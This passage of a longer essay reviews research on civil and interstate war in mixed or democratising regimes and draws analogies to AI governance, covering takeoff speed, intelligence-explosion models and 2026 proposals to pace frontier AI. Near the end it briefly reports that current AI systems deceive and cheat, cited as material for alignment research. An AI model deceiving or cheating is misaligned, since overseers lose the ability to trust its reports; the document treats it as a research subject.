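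### Civil war in mixed regimes

*Toward a Democratic Civil Peace* (Hegre, Gates and colleagues, 2001) studied civil wars in 152 countries between 1816 and 1992. Civil wars were rare in democracies and harsh autocracies, and most common in regimes in between. Political change was also associated with violence, whether it was towards democracy or away from it. Countries that have just changed often end up in the middle, so these two patterns could have reflected a single effect. However, intermediate regimes were the most prone to civil war even when they had had time to settle.

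The usual explanation is that a harsh autocracy can crush its opponents before they organise, while a democracy gives them a way to win power without fighting. A mixed regime may let its opponents organise but still keep them from winning power.

*Changing lanes or stuck in the middle* puts more emphasis on the change, reporting that anocracies (mixed regimes) are most likely to have a civil war early in their existence. This is compatible with Hegre and colleagues' findings, since the risk could peak soon after a change and still stay above normal for decades.

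The evidence that the middle is dangerous has a more basic problem. Much of it comes from Polity, a data set that rates countries from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Vreeland (2008) pointed out in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* that parts of the rating include a category for "factional" competition, which the coding rules describe as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent". The rules even mention civil war as one form that extreme factionalism can take. So a country could receive a middling score partly because its people were already fighting.

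Suppose 5 of 100 countries with mixed institutions have a civil war, the same share as among autocracies and democracies. Now add ten countries that were scored as mixed because of factional violence, five of which have civil wars. The rate for the whole mixed group rises to 10 in 110, or about 9%, even though mixed institutions did not cause the increase. When Vreeland removed the parts of the score affected by factional violence, the relationship between mixed regimes and civil war disappeared.

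This removes the best-known statistical reason for thinking mixed regimes are dangerous, though they might still be. The pattern may also be recent. Brookings' *Democracy and civil war* (2017) cites work by Nicholas Sambanis, who compared several lists of civil wars and found that mixed regimes and political instability were statistically related to the outbreak of civil war only after 1945. *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War*, a review that draws on newer and more detailed data, reports that other researchers have challenged most of the findings in this field. It recommends studying particular features of a regime separately, since two countries can have the same overall score for different reasons.

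### How long mixed regimes last

The evidence that mixed regimes are short-lived is better. Hegre and colleagues found them less stable than autocracies, which were less stable than democracies. In a 2015 article, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård concluded that the mixture of institutions seems to be a weakness in itself. They found that the pattern could not be explained away by how researchers measure regimes, or by the possibility that mixed regimes often arise in troubled times that would have brought down any government. A plausible reason for the weakness is that the opposition has enough freedom to demand more, while the rulers still have enough power to take back what they gave.

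Hegre and colleagues inferred from these differences that lasting democracy is the most probable end point of democratisation. This could be true even if no country were aiming for it. Suppose that each year 5% of mixed regimes become democracies and 5% become autocracies, while 4% of autocracies and 1% of democracies become mixed regimes. In the long run about 69% of countries would be democracies, 17% autocracies and 14% mixed regimes, because democracies are the least likely to change.

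A durable arrangement can prevail through repeated attempts, which gives some support to handling each danger as it comes rather than planning an end state. But this requires many attempts, and countries that survive the failed ones.

### Nationalism and half-finished democracy

The best-known argument that political change leads to war between countries comes from the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder. In *Democratization and War* (1995), they accepted that mature democracies are safer but warned that states usually go through a dangerous stage on the way. In *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War* (2002), they concluded that most of this danger arises when an autocracy becomes partly democratic while its institutions are weak.

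Their explanation starts with people who did well under the old regime, such as generals, landowners and industrialists. Once ordinary people have some political power, these elites need popular support, but they don't want voters to be able to remove them. Rallying the nation against foreign enemies can win support without giving voters much control. It works best where parties, courts and newspapers are too weak to expose exaggerated threats. New politicians have a similar incentive, since they too lack established parties to help them build a following.

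When a government wins support by warning of foreign enemies, rivals can attack it for not being tough enough. In Germany before the First World War, aristocratic landowners supported the fleet that industrialists wanted, and industrialists in return supported high tariffs on imported farm goods. The government justified these policies by claiming that enemies surrounded the country. Middle-class groups such as the Navy League believed the claim and accused the government of being too weak to deal with the danger. To regain prestige, the government provoked confrontations with France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, which drew Germany's opponents closer together.

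Leaders who want peace can be pushed into war in the same way. Chile gave the vote to all male property owners in 1874. Five years later, during an economic slump, President Aníbal Pinto was trying to avoid war with Bolivia and Peru. Opposition parties needed an issue for the coming elections and called his foreign policy cowardly, while mining companies with interests in the disputed desert planted stories in favour of war. Pinto eventually declared war, apparently because he could not have stayed in office otherwise.

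Voters do not always want to fight at first. Mansfield and Snyder's *Turbulent Transitions* cites Russian polls from early 1994 in which people wanted their government to protect Russians in neighbouring countries, but not by military intervention. By 1999, after years of inflammatory news coverage and a series of bombings blamed on Chechens, Vladimir Putin could use a popular war in Chechnya to establish himself as the next president.

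A half-democratic government may also be hard for foreign governments to understand, because several groups share authority and any of them may soon lose it. In July 1914, the Austrian chief of staff wondered whether the chancellor or the head of the army ruled in Berlin. If one faction offers a compromise while another prepares for war, a rival can't safely rely on the offer.

### How large the estimated effect is

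In their 2002 study, Mansfield and Snyder looked at whether each country had changed regime over a five-year period and whether it entered a war with an outside opponent the following year. They called a move from autocracy to a mixed regime an incomplete democratic transition, and a move to full democracy a complete one. They also used a 0-to-10 index of institutional strength. The table gives their estimates of the yearly chance of entering a war for a country that is not a major power and is not in a civil war.

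| Institutional strength | After an incomplete transition | After a complete transition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 1.0% | no estimate |

Over five years, a country facing the highest of these risks would have about a 45% chance of at least one war, and a country facing the lowest would have about a 5% chance.

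The model's estimates imply that an incomplete transition to democracy added no danger of war for a country with average institutions, and made war less likely for a country with strong ones. Such a transition multiplies the odds of war by e^(2.683 − 0.515s), where s is institutional strength. The factor is about five when s is 2 but falls to 1 when s is about 5.2, and the average strength in the sample was 5.6. A country with no recent change of regime had a yearly risk of war of roughly 2.4%.

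The result is also imprecise. The figure of 2.683 has a standard error of 1.343, so it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, though some of Mansfield and Snyder's other regime measures gave clearer results.

For wars against outsiders, the study gives little support to the claim that being partway between autocracy and democracy is dangerous in itself. Mixed regimes that had stayed mixed were generally no more likely to go to war than stable democracies. Moves towards autocracy also had little effect on the risk of war. But even countries that completed the transition to democracy were more likely to start wars in the first year or two afterwards. Turkey, for example, invaded Cyprus in 1974, a year after elections returned.

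Vreeland's criticism applies to part of this work, because Mansfield and Snyder counted countries with factional competition as mixed regimes. But it cannot easily explain the whole result, since they found much the same pattern when they measured only how a country chose its chief executive, or only how far other institutions could constrain that person.

### The Ottoman cases

The most serious challenge concerns the most dangerous part of the table. Narang and Nelson (2009), in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers*, found very few cases of a country with weak institutions fighting a war after an incomplete transition. They also found that the statistical relationship between incomplete democratisation and war depended entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War.

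With so few cases, one episode can greatly change the estimated risk of war. Suppose researchers had 40 yearly observations of weak, half-democratic states, and four of them included the start of a war, a rate of 10%. If three of those wars were over the same collapsing empire, leaving them out would reduce the rate to 1 in 37, or less than 3%, which is close to the normal risk. Those three wars may have started because neighbours were competing for the empire's territory, not because elections had made anyone more nationalistic.

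Mansfield and Snyder repeated their analysis without the years of the two world wars and the Korean War, and the result held. Those exclusions would not have removed the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, in which several states fought over Ottoman land.

Narang and Nelson also complained that the case studies rarely involved weak, half-democratic states. The two cases that the 2002 article describes at length partly support this complaint. Chile in 1879 fits the theory well, with an incomplete transition and an institutional strength of 3. Turkey in 1974 had fairly weak institutions, but the data set counts its transition to democracy as complete.

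In their reply, *Pathways to War in Democratic Transitions*, Mansfield and Snyder (2009) still argued that mass participation and weak institutions together give both rising and declining elites a motive and an opportunity to stir up nationalism. The German and Chilean histories make this a believable account of how some wars begin. But Narang and Nelson's objection is about the average risk of war, and well-chosen histories alone can't show that this happens often enough to raise it.

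Later research has not settled the matter. Bogaards (2023), in *Refreshing Our Memory of a Classic*, notes that the choice of measure strongly affects which countries count as democratising, and therefore any conclusion about war. He cites a study of the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh in which a new democratic government in Armenia turned to nationalism in its struggle with the old elites, and Azerbaijan attacked. But he also cites Denison and Wiegand (2021), who found no significant link between incomplete democratisation and the use of military means in territorial disputes. They suggest that leaders of new democracies have strong incentives to seek peaceful solutions.

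Democratisation under weak institutions probably contributed to some wars, but the figure of 11% a year is too fragile to use as a general estimate. The evidence that long-settled mixed regimes are prone to wars with other countries is even weaker. The evidence that they are prone to civil war depends heavily on how researchers score regimes.

### When a transition has no destination

All of this research classifies countries by where they stand between autocracy and democracy. In *The End of the Transition Paradigm* (2002), Thomas Carothers, who had worked for years on programmes to support democracy abroad, criticised the assumption that countries in the middle are moving from one to the other. Of the nearly 100 countries that aid officials and scholars then called transitional, he thought probably fewer than 20 were clearly becoming well-functioning democracies.

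Some countries in transition had gone back to dictatorship, but most had settled into what Carothers called a grey zone. In some of these, parties alternated in office after real elections, but the politicians were corrupt and ineffective and the public had little faith in any of them. In others, one party or family dominated and used the state's money, police and broadcasters to keep winning. Carothers thought both patterns could last. He saw them as the way politics worked in many societies, and thought it was wishful thinking to call them a stage on the way to something else.

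Labeling a country as "in transition" affected the aid it received. Donors who believed that a country was moving through standard stages offered standard help, such as support for elections and then for parliaments and courts. As late as 2001, the American aid agency described the Democratic Republic of Congo, then in a devastating war, as a country in transition to a democratic, free-market society. Officials might have spent the money differently if they had asked what was keeping the existing political arrangement in place.

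Carothers' account is compatible with the finding that mixed regimes are short-lived on average, since many can still last a long time. A country can also move from one kind of mixed regime to another. If a ruling party lost power to a weak coalition and won it back ten years later, the country would have been unstable throughout without getting closer to democracy.

### What carries over to AI

Carothers' warning is the easiest to apply to AI, because it does not depend on a disputed statistic. People who speak of "the AI transition" may assume that it will end, and so accept measures they would reject if they expected them to be permanent. Suppose governments put all large data centres under an emergency agency until the dangerous period is over. If nobody can say what would show that the period had ended, the agency is in practice the new system for governing AI, and people should judge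 it as one.

Mansfield and Snyder's account of how threatened groups use nationalism may also apply to AI, though only by analogy. AI could threaten the position of companies, officials and workers at once, and any of them might find it useful to blame a foreign rival or call restraint surrender. A leader who had won support by promising to beat China would then find a pause hard to defend, much as Pinto found peace hard to defend in 1879.

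The question of who ruled in Berlin has a fairly close parallel in the autumn of 2026, when President Trump refused to work with China on AI safety although the White House had taken steps towards a hotline. Chinese officials could reasonably have been unsure whether the refusal or the earlier steps were the better guide to American policy. A rival has less reason to trust a promise if it cannot tell who is able to make and keep it.

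Mansfield and Snyder recommend that outsiders help a country develop impartial courts, professional journalism and competent officials before they press its rulers to hold fully competitive elections. The counterpart in AI would be to have inspectors, security standards and channels for handling crises in place before the most capable systems arrive. Building institutions first is sensible even if their statistics are wrong. But in both settings, the institutions would often restrain the people who have to build them, and an autocrat, for example, has little reason to create a court that can overrule him.

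Their index gives no clear support for concentrating power to make the transition safer. It rises when a country has settled rules for political competition, but also when the chief executive faces few constraints and local governments have little independence. Countries with high scores might avoid wars because of the rules, the central control, or both. These explanations would lead to very different ways of governing AI.

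The findings on mixed regimes are even weaker evidence about whether an intermediate state for AI would be safe. An international pause, for example, is not halfway between autocracy and democracy, and whether it would last depends mostly on how well its members can detect cheating. The sinkhole in missile defence resulted from the particular numbers of warheads and interceptors, and would have existed whatever political scientists had found about intermediate states in general.

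The wars over Ottoman territory, which Narang and Nelson treated as distorting the averages, may be closer to what AI strategists worry about than a typical change of regime. As the empire weakened, neighbouring states saw a chance to take land and had to consider that others might take it first. If AI suddenly weakened a major power, its rivals might reason the same way. The parallel is with the shift in power, though, and the wars would be evidence about such shifts even if none of the states involved had been holding elections.

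The largest difference is that researchers can study many national transitions, while the transition to superintelligence may happen only once for the whole world. A country whose transition fails can also get help from outside. Germany and Japan became stable democracies only after they lost the Second World War and foreign armies occupied them. If a transition involving every country failed, no outside country could defeat the aggressor or pay for rebuilding.

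Failure might also be permanent. In the earlier example, where countries moved among three kinds of regime, every country eventually reached democracy because it could keep trying. Suppose that each year in the middle regime also brought a 1% chance of a catastrophe that ended the process for good. A country starting there would then have a one-in-six chance of never reaching democracy. If there were 150 such countries, about 125 would get there, which a historian might call a success, but a single world would face a one-in-six chance of permanent failure.

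Some steps in AI policy can be reversed. A government can repeal a licensing law that turns out badly, and countries can try different rules and copy the ones that work. For these steps, the record of political reform is a reasonable guide, including its evidence that people recover from many mistakes. It is a poor guide to releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall all the copies afterwards.

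## How the speed of AI progress changes the answer

How many mistakes people can correct on the way to superintelligence depends partly on how long takeoff lasts.

### Time to correct mistakes

Suppose governments need six months to notice a problem with advanced AI, agree on a response and carry it out. A six-month takeoff gives them one such round, and a five-year takeoff gives them ten. Suppose also that takeoff begins with a 40% risk of catastrophe and that each round removes a fifth of the remaining risk. With these invented numbers, the risk at the end would be:

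| | Six-month takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 32% | 4.3% |
| Better preparation (half the risk at the start) | 16% | 2.1% |
| Better handling (each round removes two-fifths) | 24% | 0.2% |

In the short takeoff, better preparation lowers the risk by 16 percentage points and better handling lowers it by 8. In the long takeoff, better preparation lowers the risk by about 2 points and better handling by about 4.

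MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the problem by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The faster pace is a problem because thinking and negotiating mostly don't speed up with it. It is as if technology had kept its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

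A fast takeoff is a reason to prepare, but not necessarily a reason to choose an end state, because preparations such as inspectors and hotlines suit almost any end state. Still, choosing one becomes more urgent, because self-improving AI would widen the leader's advantage, and whoever leads at the start is more likely to be in charge at the end. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that bigger jumps in power between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones do.

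A slow takeoff also carries risk, because it keeps the world in the dangerous period for longer. A 3% risk of catastrophe each year adds up to about 37% over fifteen years. A two-year takeoff would be safer unless its yearly risk were above about 20%.

A fast takeoff might well be more dangerous, because a sudden shift in power gives a declining state more reason to attack than a gradual one does, as in the earlier example of two states dividing an income. A slow takeoff makes such an attack less likely but leaves more years in which an unrelated crisis could start a war. If takeoff lasted for decades, people would need an arrangement that could last that long, so they would again have to consider the questions about end states.

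### The case for a rapid takeoff

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of work AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year when they wrote. It was growing that fast because running a model of a given quality was getting about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power companies had to run models on was growing about 2.5-fold.

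Suppose AI's contribution to research equals that of all human researchers on some future date. If AI's contribution grows 25-fold a year, it was only 4% of the human contribution a year earlier. A year later, total research effort will be thirteen times what it was on that date. People who judged by past experience would have had little warning.

Such growth can't continue indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow about 10,000-fold more before they run into limits such as electricity supply, probably within a decade. Even so, they estimate that AI research effort would grow about a hundred-billion-fold over that decade. They give roughly even odds that AI systems would keep improving their own software, in which case research effort could grow even faster.

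A useful tool does not always start such a loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers time, including those designing the next photocopier, but the effect faded almost at once. Progress can be rapid and sustained only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, many times in a row.

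Ord examines the loop with an equation from growth economics. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI systems that do AI research, with computing power held constant. Then

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

Here *k* is a constant. The first effect, λ, measures how much adding researchers helps. It is 1 if twice as many researchers achieve twice as much, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The second, β, measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

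Suppose λ is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Ten doublings then take just under six years if β is 0.5, and about thirty if β is 1. A moderate disagreement about β, which measures how fast ideas run out, can therefore make a takeoff about five times longer.

When r is above 1, the equation gives infinite efficiency at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and he shows that the result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real systems improve in steps, because building the next one takes time. He calls the length of each step the *generation time*. Efficiency can become infinite by a given date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

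He illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of the computers' speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the computers are only 64 times as fast after four years as at the start.

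That limit would keep progress from becoming infinite, but it wouldn't make the takeoff slow. The computers' speed could double twelve more times over the next year, making them another 4,096 times faster. Ord finds that even with a fixed generation time, growth can be faster than any exponential. His result is more useful for policy than for reassurance, because a government could require developers to take longer over each generation.

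### Reasons for doubt

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that a system may become harder to improve as it becomes more intelligent. If the difficulty rises in proportion to the system's ability to improve itself, the two effects cancel, and intelligence grows by roughly the same amount each year instead of exploding.

Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest sceptical works. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that hardware will run into physical limits. He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power, since exponential growth in computing has often produced only steady gains at tasks such as chess.

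The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that β is above zero, meaning that ideas get harder to find. It is weaker evidence against a fast takeoff, because a research workforce growing 25-fold a year would expand 18-fold in about eleven months.

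Slow steps in research are a more serious obstacle. If AI made nine-tenths of research almost instantaneous but the remaining tenth took as long as before, research would go about ten times faster, however capable the AI became. That is just enough for a century of progress in a decade. If three-tenths could not be sped up, the same progress would take about thirty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving much faster than drug development or particle physics. AI research is mostly computer science, but it still needs large experiments that require chips.

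### How much AI research AI already does

By June 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He says that no model can yet build its successor without human help. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

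The loop has clearly begun, but these figures do not show whether it will keep accelerating. If writing code used to take half of researchers' time and AI reduced that to almost no time, research would go about twice as fast, but further improvements in coding would add very little. The evidence for an explosion would be much stronger if the speed-up grew from one generation of models to the next.

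The November survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly argues that improvement over a few generations does not establish sustained acceleration, and that a large gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next arrive sooner. Shortages of computing power and the rising cost of checking new systems could also slow the process.

Planners who don't know how fast takeoff will be should probably give more weight to the fast case than its probability alone suggests. An inspection system built for a two-year takeoff would still be useful if takeoff lasted twenty years, but a plan that relies on twenty years of learning from mistakes would fail in a two-year takeoff because there wouldn't be time to carry it out. Agreements to share power are easiest to reach while every side still thinks it might lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some measures, including these agreements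 and reforms of slow institutions, are possible only before an intelligence explosion.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

Pacing means slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping progress altogether. In June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. OpenAI endorsed the employees' July letter on tools for a slowdown, in a statement included in Mowshowitz's post on the letter. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period in September.

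In his November essay, Amodei turned the idea into proposals for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. The proposals would also limit the speed of self-improvement by making a company wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

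The wait would lengthen part of Ord's generation time. Amodei calls it "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The delay in pretraining its next model will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if its safety and security work is not far enough along. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. The Straits Times reports that the company has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

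A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay might just be a normal gap between training runs. Outsiders can't easily tell, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access to the company's plans.

### How much time pacing would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these measures. Its median estimate is that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

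| Measure | Forecast by | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Lifland | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
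| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months to fully automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but only a large error could explain the gap between three days and six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may therefore set Anthropic back considerably in the race while giving the world very little extra time.

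Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model in turn. Research continues during each wait because developers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose there are ten new models before superintelligence, and research runs at 80% of full speed during each 60-day wait. Each wait then delays progress by 12 days, for a total of 120 days. If each model were a much bigger improvement on the last, relying on the old one would slow research more, so the same rule would slow a fast takeoff more than a gradual one.

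Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they are not independent. Lifland also says the uncertainty is high, and the estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that the rule applies to every small improvement.

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock reply that the current proposals would not provide that much time. On their figures, lengthening the wait from 14 days to 60 delays superintelligence by another 89 days, or nearly two days for every extra day of waiting. If that ratio held for longer waits, a year's delay would require a wait of about six months.

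The value of a 126-day delay depends on how fast safety research moves. If a 20% risk of catastrophe halves every ten years, the delay lowers it to 19.5%. If the risk halves every year, the delay lowers it to about 16%, and a two-year delay would lower it to 5%. Amodei has some reason to expect fast progress, since researchers can now study real systems that deceive and cheat. Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough to align superintelligence with high confidence, and wants a slowdown of many years.

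### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested the companies might want rules that keep out new competitors.

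The suspicion is reasonable, because fixed costs hurt small companies most. If audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend half. The timing of Anthropic's June call for a pause has also raised doubts. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that the call came days after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

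But parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself would more likely ask for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits. The waiting period also applies only to frontier models that are much more capable than earlier ones, so it would bind the leading developers before any start-up.

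Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a better objection. He thinks Amodei is right about the danger but cannot reconcile his moral concerns with his financial interests, and notes that those concerns did not lead Amodei to delay the share sale. Karpf argues that outside supervision works for banks because regulators can impose serious penalties. He was writing about the September essay, and the November plan partly answers his objection by giving the government power to block models. Anthropic's voluntary measures do not answer it. The company chose 14 days even though its chief executive recommends at least 60, which supports Karpf's doubts about relying on the industry to restrain itself.

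In September Sacks had told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline them rather than government approval. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid harms it could pay for. It is a much weaker restraint on a global catastrophe, because the company could not pay the damages and there might be no courts left to award them. Amodei and Mowshowitz want both liability and regulation.

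Distrust of competitors, which speeds up the race in Tan's model, also gives a company a reason not to slow down alone. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. But every company can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one, and they can't all be right. If a rule bound all of them, none would have to decide whether to trust the others.

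### What the delay is for

Amodei himself once doubted that delay would help, and he writes that the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If researchers had no useful work to do, a pause would only have postponed the danger.

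He now answers that current models are "an almost endless gold mine" for alignment research, and that the public also needs time to deliberate. This is a good answer as long as the research makes progress. But it leaves open when the slowdown should end, and if a government set only an end date, little might have changed by then.

A slowdown therefore needs a condition for ending it, but that condition need not describe the final world order. Lifland's condition is that people should know with high confidence how to build dangerous AI systems safely before anyone builds them. Anthropic has set a much weaker condition by promising to wait beyond January if its safety and security work falls short. So far, Anthropic decides what counts as falling short, and it has a financial interest in that decision.

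The choice of end state matters again when the delay is long. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the one- or two-year delay he wants could use up the whole lead. Because he is unwilling to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, there is a limit to how long he would have the United States wait without an agreement. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.
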